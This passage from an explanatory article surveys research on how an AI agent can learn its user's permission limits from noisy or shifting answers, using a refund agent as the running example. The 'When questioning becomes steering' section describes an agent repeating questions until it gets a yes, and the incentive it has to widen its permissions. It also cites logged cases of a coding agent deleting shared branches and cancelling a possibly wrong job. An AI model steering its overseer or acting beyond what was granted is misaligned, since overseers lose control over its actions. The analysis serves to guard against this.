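A simpler remedy is to discard less after each answer. In *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions*, Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues (2025) let the two halves of each split overlap by an adjustable amount. Suppose the refund agent has narrowed the limit to between $256 and $511, and the manager wrongly refuses $384 when the true limit is $400. With an overlap of a tenth of the range on each side, the agent keeps limits up to about $409, including the true one. Each answer leaves 60% of the range instead of 50%, so cutting 1,024 possible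 limits to about 30 takes seven questions instead of five. The overlap protects against mistakes close to the limit, but a careless yes to $1,000 would still lead the agent to the wrong limit.

### When errors are most common at the limit

On the manager's earlier curve, errors cluster near the limit instead of occurring at a fixed rate. Gretta and Price study a model, first posed by Karp and Kleinberg, in which the probability of a yes can follow any curve that moves in one direction. The learner looks for a point where that probability is within a chosen tolerance of a target, here 50%.

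The table applies this to the manager's curve, which crosses 50% at $400.

| Acceptable probability of a yes | Amounts that qualify | Information bound for 1,024 limits |
|---|---|---|
| 20–80% | $372–$428 | 36 questions |
| 30–70% | $383–$417 | 84 questions |
| 40–60% | $392–$408 | 344 questions |

Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of questions. These figures are for the hardest curve, where answers far from the limit are no more reliable than those at the edge of the acceptable range. This manager's answers about $200 or $700 are much more reliable than that. If the agent knew the shape of the curve, about 25 answers near the limit would locate the limit with a standard error of $8.

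The probabilistic method needs a change here because several amounts near the limit may be almost indistinguishable, so none may stand out as the most likely. Gretta and Price prove that the search still asks a good share of its questions about acceptable amounts. Their algorithm therefore picks a few candidates, evenly spaced through the sorted list of amounts it has asked about, and runs a second search among them. In their tests with a tolerance of ten percentage points, it beat repetition whenever there were at least 1,000 positions to search. With a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many questions. Two earlier algorithms did worse than repetition in the same tests, although in theory the number of questions they need grows more slowly.

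Mistakes may also come in runs, as when a tired manager approves everything for ten minutes. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (Xu, 2026) studies a search that checks at every step whether the target is still in the current range and backs up if it seems not to be. Errors can depend on earlier ones, and a run of wrong answers may even be certain, but there is a limit on how predictable the whole series can be. With independent errors, the number of questions grows in proportion to how many times the range must be halved. At the weakest level of randomness the proof covers, the bound on questions grows with the cube of the number of halvings, so for ten halvings it is a multiple of 1,000 instead of 10. Restarting the search doesn't supply fresh randomness, so an agent that suspects the manager is tired should wait before asking again.

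### Errors that repetition cannot remove

All these methods assume that correct answers will eventually outnumber wrong ones. If the manager misreads a question in the same way every time, asking it five times is no better than asking once. Angluin and colleagues note that persistent errors are generally harder to handle than errors that vary, because conflicting answers at least show that something is wrong. The learner has to find persistent errors by comparing answers to related questions, much as an error-correcting code uses some digits to check others.

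Angluin and colleagues let an adversary choose which cases get bad answers, but limit the number of these answers. In one of their two models, the user may say "don't know", but every yes or no is correct. In the other, the user may give wrong answers. In both, the learner may also propose whole rules, and any counterexample the user gives is correct.

In the file-deletion example, suppose the user would let the agent delete its own files from finished jobs, but always mistakenly says no when asked about a file that meets only those two conditions. The agent therefore concludes that the file must also have a backup. If the user then gives an unopened file as a counterexample, the agent adds a second rule that is also too narrow. The agent discovers the error only when the user gives a counterexample that meets just the two original conditions.

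Monotone DNF rules like this one can still be learned efficiently in both models, as long as there are few bad answers. Finite automata and decision trees can also be learned despite wrong verdicts. But some classes of rules take vastly more questions to learn with wrong verdicts than with "don't know" answers, since a "don't know" marks the case as doubtful.

The guarantee for wrong verdicts depends on reliable counterexamples, but people often overlook errors when they review a rule. Wrong approvals are particularly dangerous because the agent may act on them before anyone notices. Angluin and colleagues also describe a result by Angluin and Slonim for a user who sometimes refuses a case they should allow but never allows one they should refuse. Angluin and Slonim's method can learn monotone DNF rules with high probability when these errors are random, even if the user repeats the same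 error when asked about a case again.

### Leaving part of the boundary undefined

In the basic "don't know" model, the learner succeeds even if it classifies the doubtful cases arbitrarily. This is reasonable for an unclear digit that could be a 5 or a 7, but an agent shouldn't treat its manager's uncertainty about a refund as permission to pay it.

In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994), the learner must also find the gaps in the teacher's knowledge. The teacher may say "don't know" about a case only if their other answers don't already settle it. A manager who allows a $350 refund and refuses a $450 one can be unsure about $400 but not about $300. The agent can find the largest refund the manager allows and the smallest they refuse with two binary searches, which take at most 20 questions in total. It then knows to bring refunds between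 those two amounts to the manager.

Frazier and colleagues show that a learner can still learn monotone DNF rules and "boxes", which set a lower and an upper limit on each measurement. The gaps make some other rules much harder to learn. People may also not meet the consistency requirement. In the experiment by Hampton and colleagues, an "unsure" option didn't make answers about categories more stable, so the edges of the gap may be as blurred as the original boundary.

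In *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) do not require consistent answers near the boundary. Answers there may be wrong or "don't care", but answers elsewhere are correct. They also assume that real cases never fall in the unclear region, so the learner can classify it either way. Under these conditions, they show how to learn a rule that combines two straight-line boundaries, such as a refund policy that requires a request to satisfy two separate trade-offs between price and delay. They also give algorithms for several kinds of monotone DNF rule.

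The assumption fits handwriting fairly well, because hardly anyone writes a digit halfway between a 5 and a 7. Whether it fits refunds depends on the shop. For the manager in the example, the unclear region runs from about $356 to $444. If requests are spread evenly from $0 to $1,023, about 9% fall in that region. An agent that applied a $400 limit there would disagree with the manager on 27% of those requests, or 2.3% of all requests. But if a $400 coat accounts for 30% of requests, the agent would disagree with the manager on half of those, or 15% of all requests.

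A small random sample proves little about how common unclear cases are. If none of 30 requests falls in the unclear region, the true share could still be almost 10%. Even if such cases are rare, a mistake in one can do serious harm, such as deleting a file needed for a court case, so an agent that deletes files should let its user decide every case in that region.

### Using "don't know" to find the boundary

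A "don't know" can be more informative than a yes or a no. Suppose the agent knows that the manager hesitates only within $44 of the limit. If the manager says "don't know" about $400, only 89 of the 1,024 possible limits remain. A binary search would need about three and a half error-free answers to rule out as many.

*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) gives an algorithm that uses "don't know" answers to find a boundary, without knowing in advance how wide the region of hesitation is. It asks repeatedly about three points, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the current range. If the user says "don't know" significantly more often at the middle point than at one of the outer points, the boundary must be closer to the middle point. The algorithm then cuts off the quarter of the range beyond that outer point. It also tracks the yes and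 no answers, and narrows the range as soon as either kind of evidence is strong enough.

For example, suppose the range is $300 to $500 and the manager is undecided 10% of the time at $350 but 60% of the time at $400. The limit must be above $375, halfway between $350 and $400, so the agent can safely drop the part of the range below $350.

An agent can use "don't know" answers to find a boundary only if they become steadily more common all the way to it. If the manager is undecided 68% of the time at every amount from $300 to $500, those answers don't show where in that range the limit lies, and the agent has to rely on yes and no answers. Hesitation must also depend only on distance from the boundary. A manager might hesitate more at $450 than at $350 because more money is at stake, and the agent would then place the limit too high.

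When the condition holds, the agent can need far fewer questions. Yan and colleagues compare a labeller whose answers become random near the boundary with one who stops answering there but never gives a wrong answer. If each labeller's usefulness is proportional to the case's distance from the boundary, locating the boundary to within 1% of the range takes on the order of 10,000 questions with the first labeller and 100 with the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. These calculations assume that the labeller answers afresh each time a question is repeated, so the agent would have to disguise the repeats.

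Forcing people to decide can hide useful information. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examined transcripts of interviews with 20 people who were deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, and eight did so on at least two of their three choices. In simulations with similar choices, a learner needed considerably fewer questions when the simulated people could say they were undecided. Forced answers caused large errors by some measures and small ones by others, depending on how the simulated people settled the choices they found difficult. No real person used the learner, so the reduction in questions in practice is unknown.

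The agent can also abstain when a case is nearly a coin toss. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) describes an algorithm in which the learner calculates a range for the probability of a yes and uses it to decide whether to ask. Suppose the agent treats anything from 40% to 60% as too close to call. If the range for a coat is 42% to 58%, the agent leaves coats of that kind to the manager and stops asking about them. If the range is 55% to 90%, it doesn't ask, because it already knows that yes is the likelier answer. It asks only when the range is something like 35% to 75%, because another answer could change what it does.

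### Asking which of two cases is closer

In the tests on sequences of actions, replacing verdicts with comparisons raised the total number of questions. For other rules, asking which of two cases is easier to accept can sharply reduce that number. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) show this in *Active classification with comparison queries* for the straight-line trade-off between price and delay. Learning that rule from verdicts alone can require a verdict on almost every past request. If users also answer comparisons, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests.

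In each round, the agent picks 30 undecided requests at random and asks for a verdict on each. It then uses comparisons to find the allowed request closest to being refused. On a chart of price against delay, it draws the smallest polygon containing all the allowed requests and extends the two edges that meet at that closest request. Every point between the extended edges must also be allowed, because moving along either edge leads away from the boundary or parallel to it. The agent does the same for the refused requests. Each round has at least a one-half probability of settling at least half of the remaining requests.

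Each round can take 60 questions, so the method is of little use for a small pool. For 1,000 requests, the guaranteed limit is about 1,200 questions on average, which is more than asking for a verdict on every request. For a million requests, it is about 2,400. The general guarantee also fails with three or more measurements, because some sets of requests then require a number of questions proportional to their size. It still holds if the measurements have few possible values or if no request lies too close to the boundary, but the difficult requests are the ones close to the boundary.

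*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) allows for errors in both verdicts and comparisons. It shows that comparisons reduce the problem to finding a threshold. In the simplest case, the agent sorts the requests from most to least acceptable, then finds where the manager's verdict changes. For 20 requests, finding that point takes five verdicts, but sorting them completely can take 62 comparisons or more. Asking for a verdict on all 20 would be quicker unless comparisons were much easier or much more reliable.

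Some preferences don't show up in comparisons of single cases. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who cares mostly about equal treatment and slightly about family. When this person is asked who should benefit in one case, their concern for equality favours neither side, because it depends on what happens in the other cases. Their answers reflect only the slight preference for family, so the learner infers a rule that always favours relatives. A manager who wants to treat two branches equally, or to keep total refunds under a monthly budget, could mislead the agent in the same way, so the agent has to ask about such aims directly.

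### Asking again or asking someone else

An agent that can ask only a fixed number of questions can use some of them to recheck old answers. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) recheck the labels of cases near the current boundary and labels that don't fit those of similar cases. They tested this on image classifiers trained with 30% of the labels wrong. Late in training, their method reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 88% when labels were rechecked at random. The corresponding figures were 74% and 69% on clothing, and 47% and 43% on photographs of objects.

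They also tested errors that followed a pattern, such as labelling a 7 as a 1. Without rechecking, the final accuracy on digits was 70%. Random rechecking raised it to 74%, an existing method called ActiveLab to 84%, and the new method to 85%, although ActiveLab was ahead for part of the training. All these tests used a simulated annotator, and the mathematical analysis treats repeated mistakes as independent, but persistent errors are not.

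A label that doesn't fit its neighbours may also be a real exception. If the manager allows a $90 refund for worn shoes after refusing several similar ones, the shoes may have been faulty. Or the manager's standard may have changed, so both answers were right at the time. The agent should show the manager both cases and ask what differs, because just repeating the question encourages the manager to change an answer that was right.

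When several people can answer, the agent can send each case to the most suitable person. Ahadi and colleagues give each case to one labeller and limit how many cases each labeller takes. They match uncertain cases with more accurate labellers so that the least reliable label is as reliable as possible. The method had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy in most of their tests, which included sorting real warranty claims. It requires a good estimate of each labeller's accuracy and assumes that everyone is trying to give the same correct answer.

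That second assumption fails for the refund agent. A more experienced colleague may know more about refunds than the manager, but doesn't know better what this manager wants. An assistant who knows the manager well could still answer the easy questions. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* studies a more extreme version of this arrangement, for rules with a single threshold. The learner can still find the threshold with a manageable number of questions when most of the workers may be trying to mislead it, provided it can occasionally consult someone who is always right. A manager who makes mistakes near the limit would not fully meet that condition.

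### Choosing which answers to offer

For most questions, yes and no are enough. Near the boundary, the agent should also offer "don't know" and ask why, because indecision can have different causes. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, where nothing important favours either choice, from conflict, where strong reasons favour both. The user may also be missing a fact.

| Answer | What the agent should infer | What it should do with similar refunds |
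|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | Probably which side of the boundary the case is on | Follow the verdict, but recheck it if the case is close |
| "Either is fine" | More questions about this case have little value | Pay, if the manager agrees that it needn't ask |
| "I'm torn" | Important reasons conflict | Leave them to the manager |
| "It depends" | The description lacks a fact | Ask about the fact and record it in future |
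| "Probably yes" or "probably no" | Which side the case is likely to be on, and that it may be close | Ask before paying until the agent knows how reliable such answers are |

Graded answers such as "probably yes" carry more information than a plain yes, but only if the agent knows how the manager uses them. One manager may say "probably" about anything over $100, and another only when they are almost undecided. To find out, the agent would have to repeat many questions and see how often the verdict changed. That may be worthwhile for a manager who answers hundreds of questions a year. If the agent can ask only 30 questions, it should use yes, no and "don't know", and follow each "don't know" with a question about the reason. It should also record a "don't know" separately from a refusal. If it counts $400 as refused because the manager hesitated, it will set the limit too low and may never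 ask about that amount again.

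## Handling a standard that changes as the user answers

A manager who says "don't know" about a refund may never have needed a rule for it. Suppose the manager refunds only the person who paid, and the agent asks about a coat a customer received as a gift. The manager might decide that a gift receipt is good enough, which would add an exception to the old rule. Or they might realize that they care about the coat's condition, not who paid for it. This realization would replace the rule, so some of their earlier answers would no longer show what they want.

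*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term concept evolution for such changes in a person's idea of what they are labelling. Lecture notes on labelling from the University of Cambridge (2024) distinguish this from concept drift, in which the labels change over time. The manager's limit may drift if the company halves its refund budget, and their concept evolves if they work out what they think about gifts, but the agent sees changed answers in both cases.

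### Nine experts and 200 web pages

Kulesza and colleagues had nine machine learning experts label the same 200 pages in two sessions, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that the experts gave the same label both times for 81.7% of the pages on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The average expert therefore changed about 37 labels.

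For six of the nine experts, the changes were too lopsided to be explained by chance. The researchers used a test of symmetry, which compares the number of labels that changed in each direction. If an expert changed 37 labels between yes and no, a split of 25 to 12 would be just uneven enough to count as significant.

The other three experts may also have changed their standard. Someone who switches criteria can change equal numbers of answers in each direction, and the test would miss it. Two sessions also cannot show what caused the changes, because either labelling 200 pages or spending four weeks doing other things could have changed the experts' answers.

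### Structured labelling

An ordinary labelling tool offers two piles, yes and no. Once a page is in a pile, the user has no easy way to find it again or remember why they put it there. Structured labelling lets the user make groups within each pile and tag each one with a name. In Amershi's example, someone sorting pages about cats makes separate groups for lions, blogs and cat posters. They can move, merge or split the groups later, so if they change their mind about lions, they can move all the lion pages at once.

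An assisted version also suggests a group for each new item and shows similar items. A patent on the method, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes how the program can choose the group by measuring how similar the new item is to the items already in each group.

Groups also let a user put off a decision. In the experiments, people building a classifier for travel pages set aside pages about photography, rental cars and medical tourism, and later decided how to label each kind.

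People preferred structured labelling to the ordinary tool. They revised significantly more labels with it and labelled more consistently. Amershi doesn't report how it affected speed. Naming and arranging groups takes longer than answering yes or no, but it can save time later. If the refund agent has 12 gift refunds in one group and the manager changes their mind about gifts, one answer can correct all 12. Asking about them separately would take six minutes at 30 seconds each.

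### The cost of waiting for an insight

Huang, Li and colleagues modelled this kind of delayed decision mathematically in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*. In their example, a person labelling web pages about basketball comes across a page selling basketball jerseys. The person says "don't know" to that page and others like it, then suddenly decides how to treat all of them.

In the model, the user can label some cases from the start but abstains on one or more kinds of case they haven't decided how to label. Each question about a new case of an undecided kind has probability β of producing an epiphany, after which the user answers every question about that kind correctly. Repeating a question doesn't help.

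Like Cohn and colleagues' learner, this one asks only about cases on which its hypotheses disagree, and it changes nothing after a "don't know". On average, the user needs 1/β questions about an undecided kind to reach an epiphany. To be nearly certain of one, the learner has to allow for more. The calculation is the same as for random checks of a proposed rule, with β in place of ε. Huang and colleagues allow a δ/4 chance that no epiphany comes in time, where δ is the acceptable chance that the whole procedure fails, and get

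q = (1/β) ln(4/δ)

If gift refunds have a β of 10% and δ is 5%, the manager needs ten questions about gifts on average, but the guarantee allows for 44. The full bound allows three times that, about 131 extra questions, because the learner also asks questions the manager can answer while it waits for the epiphany. It then adds the questions needed to learn the rule from the answerable cases and to learn it from scratch afterwards. The actual total should usually be lower, since the proof assumes that the learner starts again after the epiphany.

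The number of extra questions also depends on where the undecided cases are. Huang and colleagues simulated a search for a threshold at the middle of a range, with a permitted error of 5%. When the user was undecided about the fifth of the range around the threshold, the number of extra questions grew almost in proportion to 1/β. When the undecided fifth was well above the threshold, β made almost no difference, because answers about other cases soon settled the undecided ones. For example, a manager with a $400 refund limit may be undecided about refunds of $700 to $900, but doesn't have to decide about them if refusing $600 implies refusing anything larger.

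The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits. The learner had to tell 5s from other digits, and the simulated user was at first undecided about either 3s, which resemble 5s, or 1s, which don't. When the user was undecided about 3s and β was small, active learning needed as many labels as random selection. When the user was undecided about 1s, it needed far fewer, whatever the value of β.

These simulations involved no real people and rest on the assumption that an epiphany never reverses. Huang and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by showing the user a screenful of similar cases without asking for a label on each. The refund agent could put six past gift refunds on one screen and ask how the manager wants to handle gifts in general.

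### When the mix of cases moves the boundary

A standard can also change without the user gaining any insight. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and by the last 200 dots they were calling dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start. Students for whom the share stayed at half didn't change their judgments in this way.

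The shift appeared again in a study of 39 students, even though the experimenters warned those in the changing condition that blue dots would become less common. In another experiment, with 91 students, Levari and colleagues asked some to label the same dot the same way each time and offered some of those a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency. The shift occurred in every group that saw blue dots become less common. Compared with no instruction, the shift in the fitted model was about 30% smaller with the instruction and bonus, but 27% larger with the instruction alone. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one, and when blue dots became more common, students called fewer dots blue.

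The effect also appeared in more complex judgments. In a study of 48 students, those who saw threatening faces become rare began to see milder faces as threatening. In another study, people reviewed 240 research proposals, and those who saw unethical proposals become rare rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Later research supports the effect in some settings and contradicts it in others. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) describes a study that found the effect in women's judgments of body weight. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching for something in a picture usually show the opposite effect. When targets are rare, searchers become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target and miss more targets. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) still leaves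 open whether the effect is universal or depends on context. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists the 2018 paper as a candidate for replication with new data, ideally in a laboratory.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether showing people mostly borderline cases shifts where they draw the boundary. Levari and colleagues made clear cases rare on one side of the boundary and left plenty on the other. Binary search removes clear cases on both sides, so the resulting shifts might cancel out.

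An agent that has been working for a while shows the manager a more worrying mix of cases. If it pays refunds up to $400 itself and asks only about larger ones, the manager stops seeing easy approvals. If people judge refunds the way they judge dots, the manager may then begin to allow $430. The agent raises its limit to $430, which removes more approvals from the manager's view, and the limit may rise again. If judging refunds is more like visual search, the manager would become stricter instead.

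A fairly simple experiment could settle this. Two groups of managers would judge the same 20 refunds. One group would then spend an hour judging only borderline refunds while the other judged an even mix, and both would judge the original 20 again. Until someone tries it, the agent can include some clear approvals and clear refusals in every session.

Easy cases may help in other ways. The Cambridge notes describe a project in which neurologists rated videos of people with multiple sclerosis. Choosing the videos from which the program would learn most worked poorly, because people find it harder to compare similar videos than very different ones.

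### Criteria drift in judging AI output

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues saw people change their standards as they graded language model outputs, which they call criteria drift. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some to work out what those criteria were. Explaining why an output was bad led them to add criteria or refine existing ones. One participant could refine a criterion only after grading several outputs.

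A consistent set of answers can hide such a change. Shankar and colleagues also report that one person graded an output as bad to match their earlier grades, even though that person didn't think it was bad. A manager who remembers refusing a gift refund last month might refuse one today just to be consistent, and the agent would take the answer as confirmation that the standard hasn't changed.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar drift among domain experts and lay users, but questioned whether it was genuine. Some of their original concerns became less prominent once they saw outputs, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. For example, if the first five outputs are too long, a reviewer may add a criterion about length and forget to check whether the facts are right. Language models also tended to base their criteria on the outputs they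 were shown.

The refund agent can check for this by testing a new criterion on different cases. If the manager starts to care about missing tags after seeing three coats without them, the agent should ask about tags again in a later session, using cases that include shoes and kettles. If the manager cares about tags only when judging those three coats, the criterion probably doesn't belong in the rule.

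Some newer tools are designed with the expectation that criteria will change. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a system for programming instructors who check feedback that a language model has written for students. The system infers criteria from examples of the instructors' corrections. These criteria build up as the work goes on, so the system is meant to make them easy to edit and to help instructors find any that overlap or conflict.

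### Anchor cases

To distinguish a changed standard from ordinary inconsistency, the agent can ask about the same few cases, called anchor cases, at intervals. Suppose earlier answers have established that the manager's limit is about $400, with the same smooth curve as before. The anchors are five refunds for unworn coats that differ only in price, and the agent mixes them with new questions.

| Anchor | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 5 | Week 7 |
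|---|---|---|---|---|
| $320 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $360 | yes | yes | no | no |
| $400 | yes | no | no | no |
| $440 | no | no | no | no |
| $480 | no | no | no | no |

The changed answer at $400 in week 3 does not show that the limit changed, since a manager with a $400 limit is equally likely to approve or refuse that amount. The two refusals of $360 are more surprising. With the same limit, the manager would refuse $360 only 12% of the time, so two refusals in a row have a 1.4% chance.

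In total, three answers changed between weeks 1 and 5 or between weeks 3 and 7, all from yes to no. Three random changes would all go the same way 25% of the time, so the direction of the changes isn't enough to show that the user's standard changed.

The agent can do better by calculating how probable all ten answers from weeks 5 and 7 are under each explanation. If the limit is still $400, the probability of those answers is 0.26%. If the limit has fallen to $340, the probability is about 26%, or 100 times as high. That comparison is unfair because the agent picked $340 after seeing the answers. If the agent instead averages over ten possible new limits, from $300 to $500 in steps of $20 and leaving out $400, the probability is 6.8%, or 27 times as high as if the limit were still $400.

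The probability that the manager's standard has changed also depends on how often it changes. If it changes in one such period out of 20, the odds are 19 to 1 against a change before the agent sees the answers. The answers shift the odds to 27 to 19 in favour, a probability of 58%. A third round with the same answers would raise that to 92%. At 58%, the agent has good reason to ask the manager about the $360 coat, but not enough evidence to rewrite the rule without asking.

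Anchors work best at a moderate distance from the boundary. Answers at $400 vary too much to reveal a change, and the answer at $320 would probably stay the same unless the limit fell by more than $80. The set should also include cases that test other conditions, such as a cheap but badly worn costume, because if the manager has begun to judge by wear, their answers about unworn coats of different prices might not change.

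### What to do with the old answers

If the manager confirms that the limit has fallen, the agent has to decide what to do with its earlier findings. The most direct solution is to ask about old cases again. The agent can start with those on which the old and new rules differ, such as a $370 coat, and skip the $20 refunds.

The agent can also give older answers less weight, which takes none of the manager's time. Suppose it gets two answers near the limit each week and reduces the weight of every old answer by 10% a week. After a sudden change, the new answers take seven weeks to outweigh the old ones. Even if the standard stays the same, the standard error of the agent's estimate of the limit never falls below about $6.50. Reducing the weights by 30% a week shortens the delay to two weeks but raises that minimum to about $12.

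Giving older answers less weight works poorly for rare exceptions. The manager may have said once, a year ago, never to pay refunds to a customer under investigation for fraud. No one has asked about such a customer since, so the answer is old, but nothing suggests it is out of date.

A recorded reason helps the agent tell which old answers still apply. If the manager refused worn coats because the supplier wouldn't take them back, and the supplier now will, the agent should ask about worn coats again but can leave the fraud rule as it is. Reasons take longer to give than verdicts, and people sometimes make them up afterwards, so the agent might ask for one only when an answer is surprising or contradicts an earlier one.

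The agent can also keep each version of the rule, with its date and the answers behind it, so the manager can undo a change they regret. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) let people training an image classifier remove labels and return to earlier models. People readily did so and ended up with better classifiers in the same amount of time. Dated versions also make it possible to judge past actions fairly. For example, a $380 refund in week 2 followed the rule that applied then, even though the manager would refuse it now.

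These methods work well together. Anchors can show that something has changed, the manager's reason can show which answers the change affects, and a few repeated questions can check the new rule before it replaces the old one. Discounting is most useful when the standard drifts slowly and the manager has no particular reason to give.

### Which judgment should count

The later judgment is the better guide when the manager has learned something. They have seen more cases by then, and the agent will act on the rule in the future. If thinking about gifts made the manager realize that the coat's condition is what matters, going back to their first answer would discard what they learned.

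But a later answer isn't always better. The manager may be tired, or may be comparing a $430 refund with the $600 ones they have just seen. Levari and colleagues note that some concepts should depend on what else is available and others shouldn't. A shopper can reasonably count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist shouldn't start calling healthy tissue a tumour because tumours have become rare. Likewise, a refund limit that comes from a fixed budget shouldn't change with the requests the manager happens to see, but a manager who wants to approve the most deserving requests each week can reasonably judge them against each other.

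When the manager's answer changes, the agent should find out why before it decides which answer to follow. It can first repeat the question in a fresh session, among a normal mix of cases and without showing the old verdict. If the answers still differ, it can show both and ask which one the manager wants to keep. Showing the old verdict too early could lead the manager to repeat it just to be consistent, as happened with the graded output.

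While the question is open, the agent should follow the stricter answer. If the manager allowed $360 in March and refused it in May, the agent should ask before paying $360. An unnecessary question takes half a minute, while a wrong refund may be hard to get back. For the same reason, a single refusal can narrow a permission at once, but a single approval shouldn't extend it to something the manager had clearly refused before.

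### When questioning becomes steering

Almost any question can influence the person who answers it. Telling the manager that a coat was a gift may change their answer, but they would accept the gift as a good reason to change it. A question steers the manager when it changes their answer for a reason they would reject if they knew about it.

An agent can do this without asking any misleading questions. On the manager's curve, a $440 refund has a 12% chance of approval. If the agent keeps asking about such refunds until it gets a yes, and treats that yes as permission, it has a 72% chance of getting permission within ten questions, even though the manager's standard hasn't changed. To avoid this, the agent should decide in advance how many times to ask, and count the refusals as well as the approvals.

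The order of the questions can also influence the answers. The agent can test for this by estimating the limit twice, once with questions that start low and once with questions that start high. With ten answers near the limit each time, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about $18. If the estimates are $60 apart, the starting point is probably affecting the result, and the agent shouldn't treat either figure as the manager's own limit.

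Li and colleagues found no overall shift in preferences among the people GPT-4 questioned in the GATE study, but those sessions lasted five minutes. An agent that questions the same manager for months has far more opportunity to influence the manager's preferences. It also has an incentive to do so if its designers reward it for interrupting less often, since wider permissions mean fewer interruptions. The agent should therefore make clear what each answer will change. A yes to "May I pay this $440 refund?" shouldn't count as a yes to "May I pay all refunds up to $440 from now on?"

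## Asking about an agent's borderline actions

An agent that mistakes a single yes for general permission acts on it and loses money or files. The harm depends on whether the agent wrongly holds back or wrongly acts, since withholding a refund makes a customer wait, while deleting a folder may destroy its contents for good. Every question also interrupts someone who has other work.

Whether an action is borderline can also depend on a long history of instructions and earlier steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes permission checks in the company's coding agent, gives examples adapted from an internal log. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job",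 and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Both actions are ordinary, but it was unclear whether the users' requests covered those particular branches and that job.

### Ask, act or refrain

Let p be the probability that the user would disapprove of an action. Let W be the loss if the agent takes an unwanted action, M the loss if it leaves out an action the user wanted, and c the cost of a question, including the interruption. If the user always answers correctly, the expected costs are:

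| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | p × W |
| Refrain | (1 − p) × M |
| Ask | c |

The agent should make the cheapest choice, so it should ask when

c/W < p < 1 − c/M

The agent should act if p is below that range and refrain if p is above it. If c/W and c/M add up to 1 or more, the range is empty and the agent gains nothing by asking. It should then act if p is below M/(W + M) and refrain otherwise.

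For the manager whose approvals fall off smoothly around $400, suppose a question costs $2 of their time, an unwanted refund costs the shop the whole amount, and wrongly refusing a customer costs it $30 in goodwill. The agent should then pay refunds up to about $300, ask about those from $300 to $453, and refuse the rest. The range extends much further below $400 than above it because a wrong payment costs more than a wrong refusal. At $356 the manager would approve nine times out of ten, but the 10% chance of losing $356 is an expected loss of about $36, far more than the $2 for a question.

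Suppose a deletion is irreversible, and that deleting a folder the office still needs would cost $20,000, while keeping one it doesn't need would cost $5.

| Action | W | M | Ask if the chance of disapproval is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a $350 refund | $350 | $30 | 0.6% to 93% |
| Delete a folder permanently | $20,000 | $5 | 0.01% to 60% |
| Move the folder to a bin that allows recovery | $10 | $5 | 20% to 60% |
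| Permanently delete a folder that costs only $1 to keep | $20,000 | $1 | never |

The agent can rarely be sure enough to delete the folder without asking. It would need about 30,000 approvals in a row to show with 95% confidence that the user would object to fewer than one such deletion in 10,000. If the folder costs only $1 to keep, the agent should leave it alone, since asking costs more than that. Moving the folder to the recoverable bin is often the best choice. With a 5% chance of disapproval, the expected cost of the move is 50 cents, so the agent can do it without asking.

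### When the answer also covers later cases

A question may be worth asking even if it costs more than it saves on the current case. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the manager is happy to refund $20 items without a receipt. Refunding one without asking has an expected cost of $1, which is less than the $2 cost of asking. But if 40 such requests arrive each year and one answer would settle them all, refunding them all without asking has an expected cost of $40. In general, if an answer settles n cases of the same kind, the agent should compare c with n times the expected cost of its best choice without asking.

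This works only if the agent's doubt is about the rule. If the manager would refuse one in 20 of these refunds for reasons that differ each time, the answer about today's request does little to help the agent predict the answer about tomorrow's.

The user may also volunteer an example, such as a refund in the payment log that the agent shouldn't have paid. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, propose that teacher and learner both choose examples, so the learner has to decide when to ask as well as what to ask. For a rule that requires some combination of six yes-or-no conditions, they calculate that an ideal teacher needs at most seven examples, while a learner that chooses its own needs between 10 and 64. They also tested the shared arrangement with human teachers. An office agent could use this arrangement by showing the manager a short daily list of its actions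 and asking only about actions that can't wait or can't be reversed.

### Asking which side effects the user minds

A plan often changes things the user never mentioned. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot divides everything it could change into free features, which the user doesn't mind it changing; locked features, which it must leave alone; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise.

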